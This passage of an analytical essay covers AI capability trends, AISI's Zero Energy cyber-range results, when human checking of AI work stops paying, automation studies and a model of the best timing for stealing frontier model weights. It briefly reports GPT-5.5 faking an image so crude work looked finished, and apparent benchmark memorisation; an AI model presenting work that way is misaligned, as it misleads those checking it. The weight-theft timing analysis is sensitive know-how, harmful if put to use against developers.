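Anthropic's higher estimate for general ability compares Mythos Preview only with earlier Anthropic models, so it may partly reflect the company catching up with its rivals, as Todd suggested. When Mythos Preview is compared with models from every company, its lead shrinks to one or two months.

Results on individual benchmarks vary even more. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Mythos Preview was 1.2 months ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, about three months ahead on the coding test SWE-bench Pro, and ten months ahead on SWE-bench Verified. The last figure is doubtful. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had barely moved for nearly a year, and OpenAI found that at least 82 of its 500 problems were faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half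 of the faulty ones, which suggests that it had memorised some of the answers.

### A harder range with no planted route

AISI's ranges had also become too easy, so it spent five months building a harder one called Zero Energy. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended network with a route through it that its designers put there. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberate route.

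The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI told the model to obtain an administrator's credential for the research part of the network and gave it no hints. The reviewers had not found a complete route to that goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which takes this detail from another summary.

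AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. The figures below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and from Help Net Security.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | none | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per run | no successes | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per run | no successes | $429 | $168 |

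A fault in the computing infrastructure cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI had been raising its forecasts of cyber ability throughout the year, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports, but progress still exceeded them. GPT-6 Astra came out only five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones.

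The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public models. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well with the simulation software, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network also had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now depend on.

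AISI also misconfigured a router when it set up the range, which let the models reach internal systems from their starting point, although they had no login details. They could therefore skip the stage in which an attacker breaks in from outside. AISI plans to correct the error and test models from both inside and outside the network.

Other features of the test may have held the models back. Help Net Security reports that better scaffolding, larger budgets and human guidance could improve the results. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI considers the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for this simulated network, but the models might do worse in a real one, where somebody may be watching for attacks.

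Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, making a similar distinction. He said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own, since many are less secure than the simulated one.

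### Can gradual improvement explain Zero Energy?

The first-failure model works for Zero Energy even though nobody specified a fixed number of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ, and its logarithm is n × ln(p). When two models face the same attack, dividing one logarithm by the other cancels n and gives roughly the factor by which the error rate per step has fallen.

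The success rates of 0% and 100% can't be used directly, because small samples can't establish that a model always fails or always succeeds. Eleven successes in 11 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts, its failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. The smallest plausible improvement is then from 26% to 72%:

ln(0.26) / ln(0.72) ≈ 4

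The error rate per step would have had to fall to a quarter of its earlier level, whereas on The Last Ones it only had to halve.

A fourfold fall in errors is equivalent to two doublings of task length, which would take more than nine months at the rate AISI estimated in February. Diario TI describes GPT-5.6 Sol as a July model, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Gradual improvement could therefore explain the result only if progress between these two models was more than four times as fast as the February trend. Progress would have to have been even faster if the true success rates were closer to 0% and 100%.

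This conclusion depends on how many attempts GPT-5.6 Sol made, and press accounts report only that all of them failed. Five failures in five attempts would be compatible with a success rate as high as 52%. Halving the error rate would then be enough, as it was on The Last Ones.

Results on shorter tasks are consistent with gradual improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, compares the same two models on exercises that each involve a single skill. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 94% of the exercises on attacking networks and 85% of those on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 100% of both. These modest gains would compound over a long attack. A model that succeeds at 85% of tasks would complete ten in a row only about 20% of the time.

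The skills did not all improve equally. On exercises in evading detection, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Zero Energy did little to test this skill because it had no security team to evade, so a range with active defenders might have shown a much smaller difference between the two models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on AISI's network, but Irregular found that the model still could not successfully attack Irregular's fully hardened targets.

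There is some evidence for a more abrupt change. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses about how the network's defences worked, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. A model could complete The Last Ones by finding the route that the designers had left for it, but on Zero Energy it had to discover one that the designers didn't know existed. If GPT-5.6 Sol could not do that kind of research at all, it would have failed however reliably it handled the other steps.

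The router mistake might also have increased the difference between the models, because a model that found the shortcut had a shorter attack to complete. If the Astra models found it and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, even a small difference in ability could have produced a large difference in success.

Records of where GPT-5.6 Sol's runs ended would help to choose between these explanations. The model probably lacked reliability if its runs ended at many different points, some of them close to the goal, or a particular skill if they all stopped at the same obstacle. Comparing the runs is harder here than on The Last Ones, because this range has no planned route and therefore no ready-made list of steps to count.

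Once a model succeeds every time, its completion rate can no longer show improvement. Both Astra models have a perfect record, but the later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a little over a third as long as the earlier one and cost about two fifths as much. That is a substantial gain for an attacker with many networks to try.

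## When does better performance change how much work gets done?

An attacker who fails to break into one network can try another. But a company that sends an AI system's work to its customers bears the consequences of every mistake that gets through, so it has to decide whether someone should check the work first. A steady rise in reliability can change that decision, and so suddenly change how many people the company needs.

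### When checking stops paying

Suppose that a task costs 100 when a person does it. An AI attempt costs 5, a human check costs 35, and a mistake that nobody catches costs 1,000. The AI system succeeds with probability q. If someone checks every attempt and a person redoes the failures by hand, the expected cost per task is:

with checking = 5 + 35 + 100(1 − q) = 40 + 100(1 − q)

Without a check, the company saves 35 but pays for every mistake:

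without checking = 5 + 1,000(1 − q)

| Success rate (q) | With checking | Without checking | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 110 | 705 | by hand, at 100 |
| 80% | 60 | 205 | AI with a check |
| 90% | 50 | 105 | AI with a check |
| 96% | 44 | 45 | AI with a check |
| 97% | 43 | 35 | AI alone |
| 99% | 41 | 15 | AI alone |

Using AI with a check costs less than working by hand once q passes 40%. After that, each extra percentage point lowers the cost by only 1, from 60 at 80% to 44 at 96%. Above about 96.1%, using AI without a check costs less than using it with one. Each extra point then lowers the cost by 10, and the cost reaches 15 at 99%.

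The cost curve bends at the threshold without jumping, but demand for checkers drops abruptly to zero. A company with 1,000 of these tasks a day would buy 1,000 checks a day just below the threshold and none just above it.

The total cost is about 44 per task on both sides of the threshold, so it doesn't show how the company's spending and losses change. Just below the threshold, the company spends about 39 per task on people, mostly on checks. Just above it, the company spends nothing on people but loses about 39 per task to mistakes, because nearly four tasks in every 100 now go out wrong.

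In general, checking stops paying when the failure rate falls below this level:

1 − q = cost of a check / (cost of an uncaught mistake − cost of redoing the task)

Cheaper checks therefore keep people in the process for longer. If a check cost 5 instead of 35, it would be worth paying for until the AI system was right 99.4% of the time. If it cost 95 or more, nearly as much as the work itself, it would never be worth paying for, and the company would go straight from doing everything by hand to using AI alone once q passed 90.5%.

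In the model, checkers catch every mistake. If they catch only 80%, using AI with a check beats working by hand only when the AI's success rate is above 79%, rather than 40%. Checking stops being worthwhile at about 95%, almost the same point as before. Poor checking therefore delays the first use of AI much more than it changes when people stop checking.

### Why many thresholds can add up to a smooth total

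Costs vary from task to task, and changing only the cost of an uncaught mistake changes the threshold a lot.

| Cost of an uncaught mistake | Success rate at which checking stops paying |
|---|---|
| 200 | 65% |
| 500 | 91.3% |
| 1,000 | 96.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | 99.96% |

Suppose each row represented a fifth of all tasks. Raising reliability from 90% to 97% would end checking on two fifths of them, and raising it from 97% to 99% would end checking on none. With thousands of kinds of task, each step would be too small to notice, so total demand for checking would decline smoothly even though each user stopped abruptly.

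Different users also notice different improvements. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but worth the higher price for difficult, complex or long tasks.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI progress on work tasks was a "rising tide" of broad and continuous improvement. It found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes able to do a narrow set of tasks. The study collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. These evaluations concern tasks, however, and a whole job can still depend on the one task that AI does badly.

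If the cost model is right, AI should first take over cheap work with little at stake. Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, while the whole market fell by 19.1%. Because the whole market also shrank, AI may not be the only cause. Some demand also moved to AI-related projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that these projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

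### How the remaining tasks limit output

Most jobs combine many tasks, and doing most of them well may not be enough. Alex Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

The economist Michael Kremer described such work in 1993 with his O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of each task:

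value of output = value of perfect output × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

As with a long task that an AI system does alone, output depends on the quality of each part multiplied together, but here people do some of the parts. If AI raises the quality of one task from 0.9 to a perfect 1, output rises by a ninth, and further progress on that task can't raise it any more.

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, applies similar reasoning to time. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, then:

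speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

When AI speeds up half of a job tenfold, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the job would only go twice as fast. The upper limit on the speedup is 1/(1 − s), where s is the automated share of the work. This limit rises from 2 to 2.5 as s goes from 50% to 60%, but from 10 to 100 as s goes from 90% to 99%. The remaining human tasks therefore hold back output for most of the way to full automation, and output rises steeply only near the end.

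In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others. Partial automation can raise workers' earnings because it makes their remaining tasks more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb argue that common measures of jobs' exposure to AI miss this effect by adding up the risk from each task separately, and so overstate how many workers AI will displace.

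Their model also produces sudden changes, even when the machines improve smoothly, because companies either automate a task or don't, and they may need to automate several tasks together. As a simplified example that ignores the worker's time, suppose a product needs two tasks, each done by hand at a quality of 0.5, and a perfect product is worth 100. The product is then worth 25 (0.5 × 0.5 × 100). A machine with a quality of 0.9 would raise this to 45 if it did one task and to 81 if it did both. If the company must pay 25 for each task it automates, automating one would add 20 in value but cost 25, while automating both would add 56 and cost 50. The company would automate nothing until machine quality reached about 0.87, then automate both tasks at once.

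*Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models companies that hand AI several neighbouring steps as a chain, and finds that productivity does not rise in proportion to AI quality. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that smooth technical change mostly shifts tasks gradually between existing jobs, but causes a sudden reorganisation when it changes the number of jobs a company divides the work into.

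### Freelance projects from start to finish

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI systems can complete whole paid projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it from real freelance assignments, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The headline score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI system's work is at least as good as the professional's.

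*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test and reported an automation rate of 2.5% for the best system. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to the Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was next at 21.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9%.

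The number of completed projects rose from about 43 with Fable 5.1 to 99 with Fable 5.2, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The longer-term rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is harder to interpret, because some of it came from changes to the test setup. For its July results, the Center gave models better software for operating a desktop computer, up to 24 hours per project, and a critic, which is a separate AI agent that sent weak work back for revision. It also let Fable 5 spend $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

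These budgets show how far a score can be from a saving. The median project cost $200. If a client pays a freelancer to redo failed work, trying AI first saves money only when:

success rate > (cost of the AI attempt + cost of the check) / price of the freelancer

At $50 per attempt, a client would need a success rate above 25% even if checking were free. Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3% in July with that budget, was far too unreliable. With a model that succeeds 41.3% of the time, the client could spend up to about $33 on checking each attempt. At $150 per attempt, the client would need a success rate above 75%, so whether Fable 5.2 is reliable enough depends heavily on what it costs to run. A model becomes worth using sooner on more expensive projects.

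Checking this work is difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a room, and a checker had to open the file to discover that its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. As models improve, their work can therefore look acceptable before it is, which makes careful checks more necessary and more laborious.

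The models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken a professional longer, so a time horizon would be a poor summary of their performance on this kind of work. They still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some that take people hours.

A high automation rate still wouldn't mean that AI could replace a freelancer. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. Somebody has already found the client, settled what the client wants and collected the files.

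Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements on average. A later round covered six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. As with the average step counts on AISI's cyber range, a model can get a respectable partial score and still fail at the whole job.

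### More code, but few more releases

Software development shows where in a production process gains disappear. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less common. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

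| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, where 1 is no change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. The number of new apps also rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not yet found them, and the data don't show which.

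Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by how badly extra code substitutes for human effort later in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that code could not substitute for human effort at all. If code and effort have equal weight, a choice made here only for illustration, one stage of their model becomes:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

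If the human effort spent on review and release stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by 26%. AI would have to reduce the effort those steps need before output could grow much more.

The study is limited because developers chose for themselves whether to adopt the tools, although adopters and the developers they were matched with had followed similar trends before adoption. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

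### One company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI.

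The company got close to its target in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with experience and doubled after roughly nine months of use. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%, climbing fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. However, He and colleagues could not separate the effects of three successive models on output. A new model may have crossed a threshold at which developers let AI write most of their code, while the amount of finished work kept rising gradually.

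Code review became the bottleneck as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, which may have been a sensible response to better code, since the company did not have to undo or repair changes more often than before. However, some mistakes take longer to surface.

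These results probably come from a favourable case. The company strongly encouraged AI use and put no limit on it. Output barely rose in the company's older code. Engineers also knew that management was counting pull requests, which may have affected how they worked.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found less human review where there were more signs of automation in open-source projects from 224 organisations that publish AI software. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. But the general gap between AI and non-AI pull requests disappears after weighting by contributor, so some of the people who use AI most may have had less review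 to begin with.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

AI developers can use a new model before anyone else and know how to get the most from it, so delays in adoption should matter less for them. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This share doesn't measure how much faster the company makes progress overall, although its rise looks like a threshold.

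METR investigated this question for 11 weeks with access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate on Anthropic's version of the ECI was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

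Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. It gave a figure of 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR attributes the difference to its inclusion of newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

A sustained doubling is therefore plausible but not established. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly.

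In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but even if they were right, the company's overall gain could be much smaller. Under Amdahl's law, making half of the work 12 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of only 1.8. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint on the company's programming as Claude wrote more of the code.

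People who have seen the same numbers disagree about whether they cross Anthropic's own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already passed Anthropic's early warning level for automated research, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. In November, Anthropic still judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic can't be confident of this after METR's findings.

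### Slow diffusion and the single user

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt those products. A breakthrough can speed up invention without speeding up product development or adoption, because organisations have to change their routines, rules and division of labour. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work to suit the motors. Caution and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous.

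The coding studies support much of this argument. Even a company that strongly encouraged AI use took ten months to double one measure of output, and developers who produced far more code did not release much more software.

Some AI adoption has been fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that counting users can mislead, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as much as someone who uses it all day. The share of code written by AI is a better measure of how intensively people use it, but it doesn't measure AI's share of finished software.

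Their argument is about how a technology spreads through an economy, so it is much weaker for purposes that need only one user. A state that runs a single stolen model against chosen targets doesn't have to wait for thousands of companies to reorganise, and it can ignore regulators and customers. It may also lose little when an attempt fails, so in the cost model it can stop checking the AI's work at a much lower level of reliability.

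Even a single user can face delays. The software company was one organisation with a clear goal, yet its developers needed months of practice to get the full benefit. An intelligence agency would also need people to choose targets and make sense of what it stole. This work would limit the agency's gains from a better hacking tool, but it would not stop the agency from using a model that could already complete an attack on its own.

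## When would a theft of model weights do the most damage?

An intelligence agency that stole a model able to finish its attacks could start using it at once. The agency's gain would depend on how long it would otherwise have waited for an equally good model. If its country has its own AI programme, that wait is the lead, meaning how much sooner one developer reaches a capability than a rival does through its own work. The examples below use a lead of seven months, close to several current estimates of how far China is behind the United States.

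### A thief who is seven months behind

Suppose first that a model's value rises steadily with its capability, by one unit a month. In month t, the developer's best model is worth t and the thief's own best model is worth t − 7. A thief who copies the developer's model in month T has a copy worth T from then on. In a later month t, the copy is ahead of the thief's own programme by:

advantage = T − (t − 7) = 7 − (t − T)

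The advantage starts at 7 units and shrinks by one unit a month as the thief's programme catches up. Plotted over time, it forms a triangle, whose area gives the total:

total advantage = 7 × 7 / 2 = 24.5 unit-months

The theft date T doesn't appear in the total, so a theft in January is worth the same as one in June.

Now suppose that a model is worthless to the thief below some threshold and fully useful above it. The developer crosses the threshold in month X, and the thief's own programme crosses it in month X + 7. A copy taken before X is useless. A copy taken between those two dates gives the thief:

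early access = X + 7 − T months

| Date of the theft | Total advantage if value rises steadily | Early access if value appears at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month before the crossing | 24.5 unit-months | none |
| At the crossing | 24.5 unit-months | 7 months |
| 3 months after the crossing | 24.5 unit-months | 4 months |

If a capability appears only once a model crosses a threshold, a thief does better to steal the weights a month after the crossing than a month before. The earlier weights would lack the capability, while the later theft gives up only a month of early access.

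### When the crossing date is uncertain

A thief rarely knows exactly when a model will cross a threshold. Suppose that the best forecast could be wrong by three months either way, and that every date in this six-month window is equally likely. If the thief steals s months into the window, there is a chance of s/6 that the crossing has already happened. In that case it happened s/2 months ago on average, so:

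expected early access = (s/6) × (7 − s/2) months

| Date of the theft | Chance that the copy is useless | Expected early access |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the window | 100% | 0 |
| Middle of the window | 50% | 2.75 months |
| End of the window | 0% | 4 months |
| 1 month after the window | 0% | 3 months |
| 4 months after the window | 50% | 0.75 months |

The thief's expected gain is highest if it steals the weights at the end of the window, three months after the forecast date. A theft then is certain to give it between one and seven months of early access. Waiting one more month reduces the expected gain by a full month. After that, the expected gain falls more slowly, because the thief's own programme may already have crossed the threshold, in which case further delay makes no difference. The gain reaches zero seven months after the window closes.

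Because this thief doesn't know the date, they get three months less early access than they would with a perfectly timed theft. A better forecast would reduce that loss, so public test results that show exactly when a model starts to complete attacks help thieves as well as defenders.

### The assumptions behind the result

The timing result holds only if the stolen copy never improves and the thief can steal only once and has enough computing power to run the model. The thief's own programme must also stay exactly seven months behind, whatever happens.

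The threshold version also assumes every month of early access is equally useful. For a hacking tool, the first months are probably worth more, because defenders with the same model can use it to find and repair flaws. The steady version assumes value rises in a straight line. If value instead grew in proportion to the length of task a model can finish, by a factor of about seven a year, a theft one year later would be worth about seven times as much.

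A thief who wanted to use a model for many purposes would face many thresholds. Different uses would become possible at different times, so the potential damage is better described as growing steadily than as jumping suddenly. Thousands of separate decisions about checking AI's work can add up to a smooth total in the same way. The timing of a theft matters most to a thief who wants one particular ability.

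### Improving a copy taken too early

The assumption that a copy never improves is the easiest to challenge, since a thief with the weights can train the model further. Suppose that the thief can improve its copy at a fraction r of the developer's pace. If it steals the model g months before the crossing, it will need g/r months to reach the threshold, and then:

early access = 7 − g × (1/r − 1) months

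If the thief works at half the developer's pace (r = ½), the early access lasts 7 − g months. A theft one month early gives six months of early access instead of none, so the thief loses no more by stealing too early than by stealing equally late. If the thief matches the developer's pace, any theft before the crossing gives the full seven months.

With the same six-month window of uncertainty, the best date for the theft depends on how fast the thief can improve the copy.

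| Date of the theft | Copy never improves | Improves at half the developer's pace | Improves at the developer's full pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the window | 0 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| Middle of the window | 2.75 months | 5.5 months | 6.25 months |
| End of the window | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |

The best time for a thief to take the weights moves from the end of the window to the middle and then to the start as the thief's ability to improve the model increases. A capable state laboratory may therefore want the weights well before the threshold, while a criminal group that can only run the stolen model would do better to wait.

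Some improvements need no training at all. The thief can write a better scaffold or allow a larger token budget, and AISI saw gains of up to 59% on its cyber ranges when it raised the budget tenfold. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the computing power used to run a model (inference compute) with the power used in pre-training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

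By this rule, a thief who spends ten times as much (one order of magnitude more) on running a model gets the equivalent of five times as much pre-training compute. Ord cites an estimate that pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024, so the extra spending would be worth roughly a year of that growth.

The rule is too generous for many tasks. Ord notes that extra inference helps most where somebody can verify the answer, and that many methods reach a plateau where more computing power adds nothing. The thief also has less room to do better if the developer or AISI already tested the model with a very large budget. But a model that looks safely below a threshold when tested with a small budget may already be above it for a thief who spends more.

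### Models that outsiders have not seen

The crossing date in these examples is when a model first works inside the developer's laboratory, which may be weeks or months before the public hears about it. If the developer keeps the model private for two months after that date, a thief who waits for the announcement gets five months of early access instead of seven. A thief with an informant at the company could act sooner. Test results and release plans, which staff discuss in meetings and chat messages, could therefore help a thief time a theft even if they contain nothing about how to train a model.

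Published models may also understate the abilities of the thief's own programme. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models before releasing them, and that Alibaba published its newest Qwen model without the full version's weights. These companies may have stronger models internally. If so, the lead in hacking and the early access that a Chinese thief would gain are both shorter than a comparison of public models suggests.

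The effect is the opposite for thieves without an AI programme of their own. They depend on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. CrowdStrike, a security company, said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. If Chinese developers remove hacking abilities from the models they publish, or stop publishing the best ones, a stolen model will be worth more to criminals and smaller states because they will have to wait longer for a free equivalent.

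### An intruder who can wait

Timing is much less of a problem for a thief with lasting access to a developer's network. It can copy each new model as it appears and discard the old one, so it doesn't need to forecast the date of the crossing. If it makes a copy every three months, its first useful copy will come an average of a month and a half after the crossing, leaving 5.5 months of early access. If value rises steadily instead, regular copying keeps the thief between four and seven months ahead of its own programme for as long as the access lasts.

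Every copy risks discovery, though, and an intruder may expect to make only one. It then has to weigh getting a better model later against the risk of losing access first. Suppose the intruder knows the crossing is three months away and has a 10% chance of losing access each month. It has a 73% chance of still having access at the crossing, so waiting gives it 5.1 months of early access on average. That is better than copying the model immediately, which gives it no early access if it can't improve the model and four months if it can improve it at half the developer's pace.

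If the monthly risk is 20%, waiting is worth only 3.6 months on average, so a thief who can improve the copy should take it now. In this model, better detection reduces the expected damage but also pushes such thieves to steal earlier. It doesn't push a thief who can't improve the copy to steal earlier, because an early copy is still useless to them.

### The cost of running a stolen model

Ord argues that stolen weights are less valuable when capability comes mainly from inference, because the thief still has to pay to run them. In his scenario, pre-training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while developers use 100 times as much computing power to run their models. A thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling by a factor of about four each year. Running the model at the scale leading companies do would cost the thief far more than the theft had saved.

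The scenario also limits how widely the thief could use the model at first. With a fixed number of chips, a model that needs 100 times as much computing power per task can do only 1% as many tasks at once.

Ord was writing when reports suggested that larger pre-training runs no longer produced worthwhile gains. Todd suggests that Mythos Preview may be about five times larger than its predecessor, which would be evidence that larger runs are worthwhile. If developers are again spending a larger share of their money on training, a thief who steals the weights avoids more of the cost.

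His argument is also much stronger for replacing office workers across an economy, which would take an enormous number of chips, than for breaking into chosen networks, which would take far fewer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so 1,000 such attacks would cost about $168,000. A thief would probably run the model less efficiently than OpenAI does, but even at ten times the price the total would be under $2 million.

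#### Access to chips

China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, but probably enough for this narrower use. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* describes how Unemployment Labs, a non-profit research group, analysed model weights that Chinese companies have published. The random numbers used to start training depend partly on the hardware, and traces of them remain in the finished model. The group found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US companies may not export to China, in six models from four Chinese companies. It tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the method was right every time.

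The group estimates that two of the models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. A developer with that many chips could also run a stolen model to carry out many attacks.

Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, points out that the companies may have used chips in data centres outside China. A thief who loaded stolen weights onto rented foreign machines would risk having the machines' owner or another government discover them. But Fernholz also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination.

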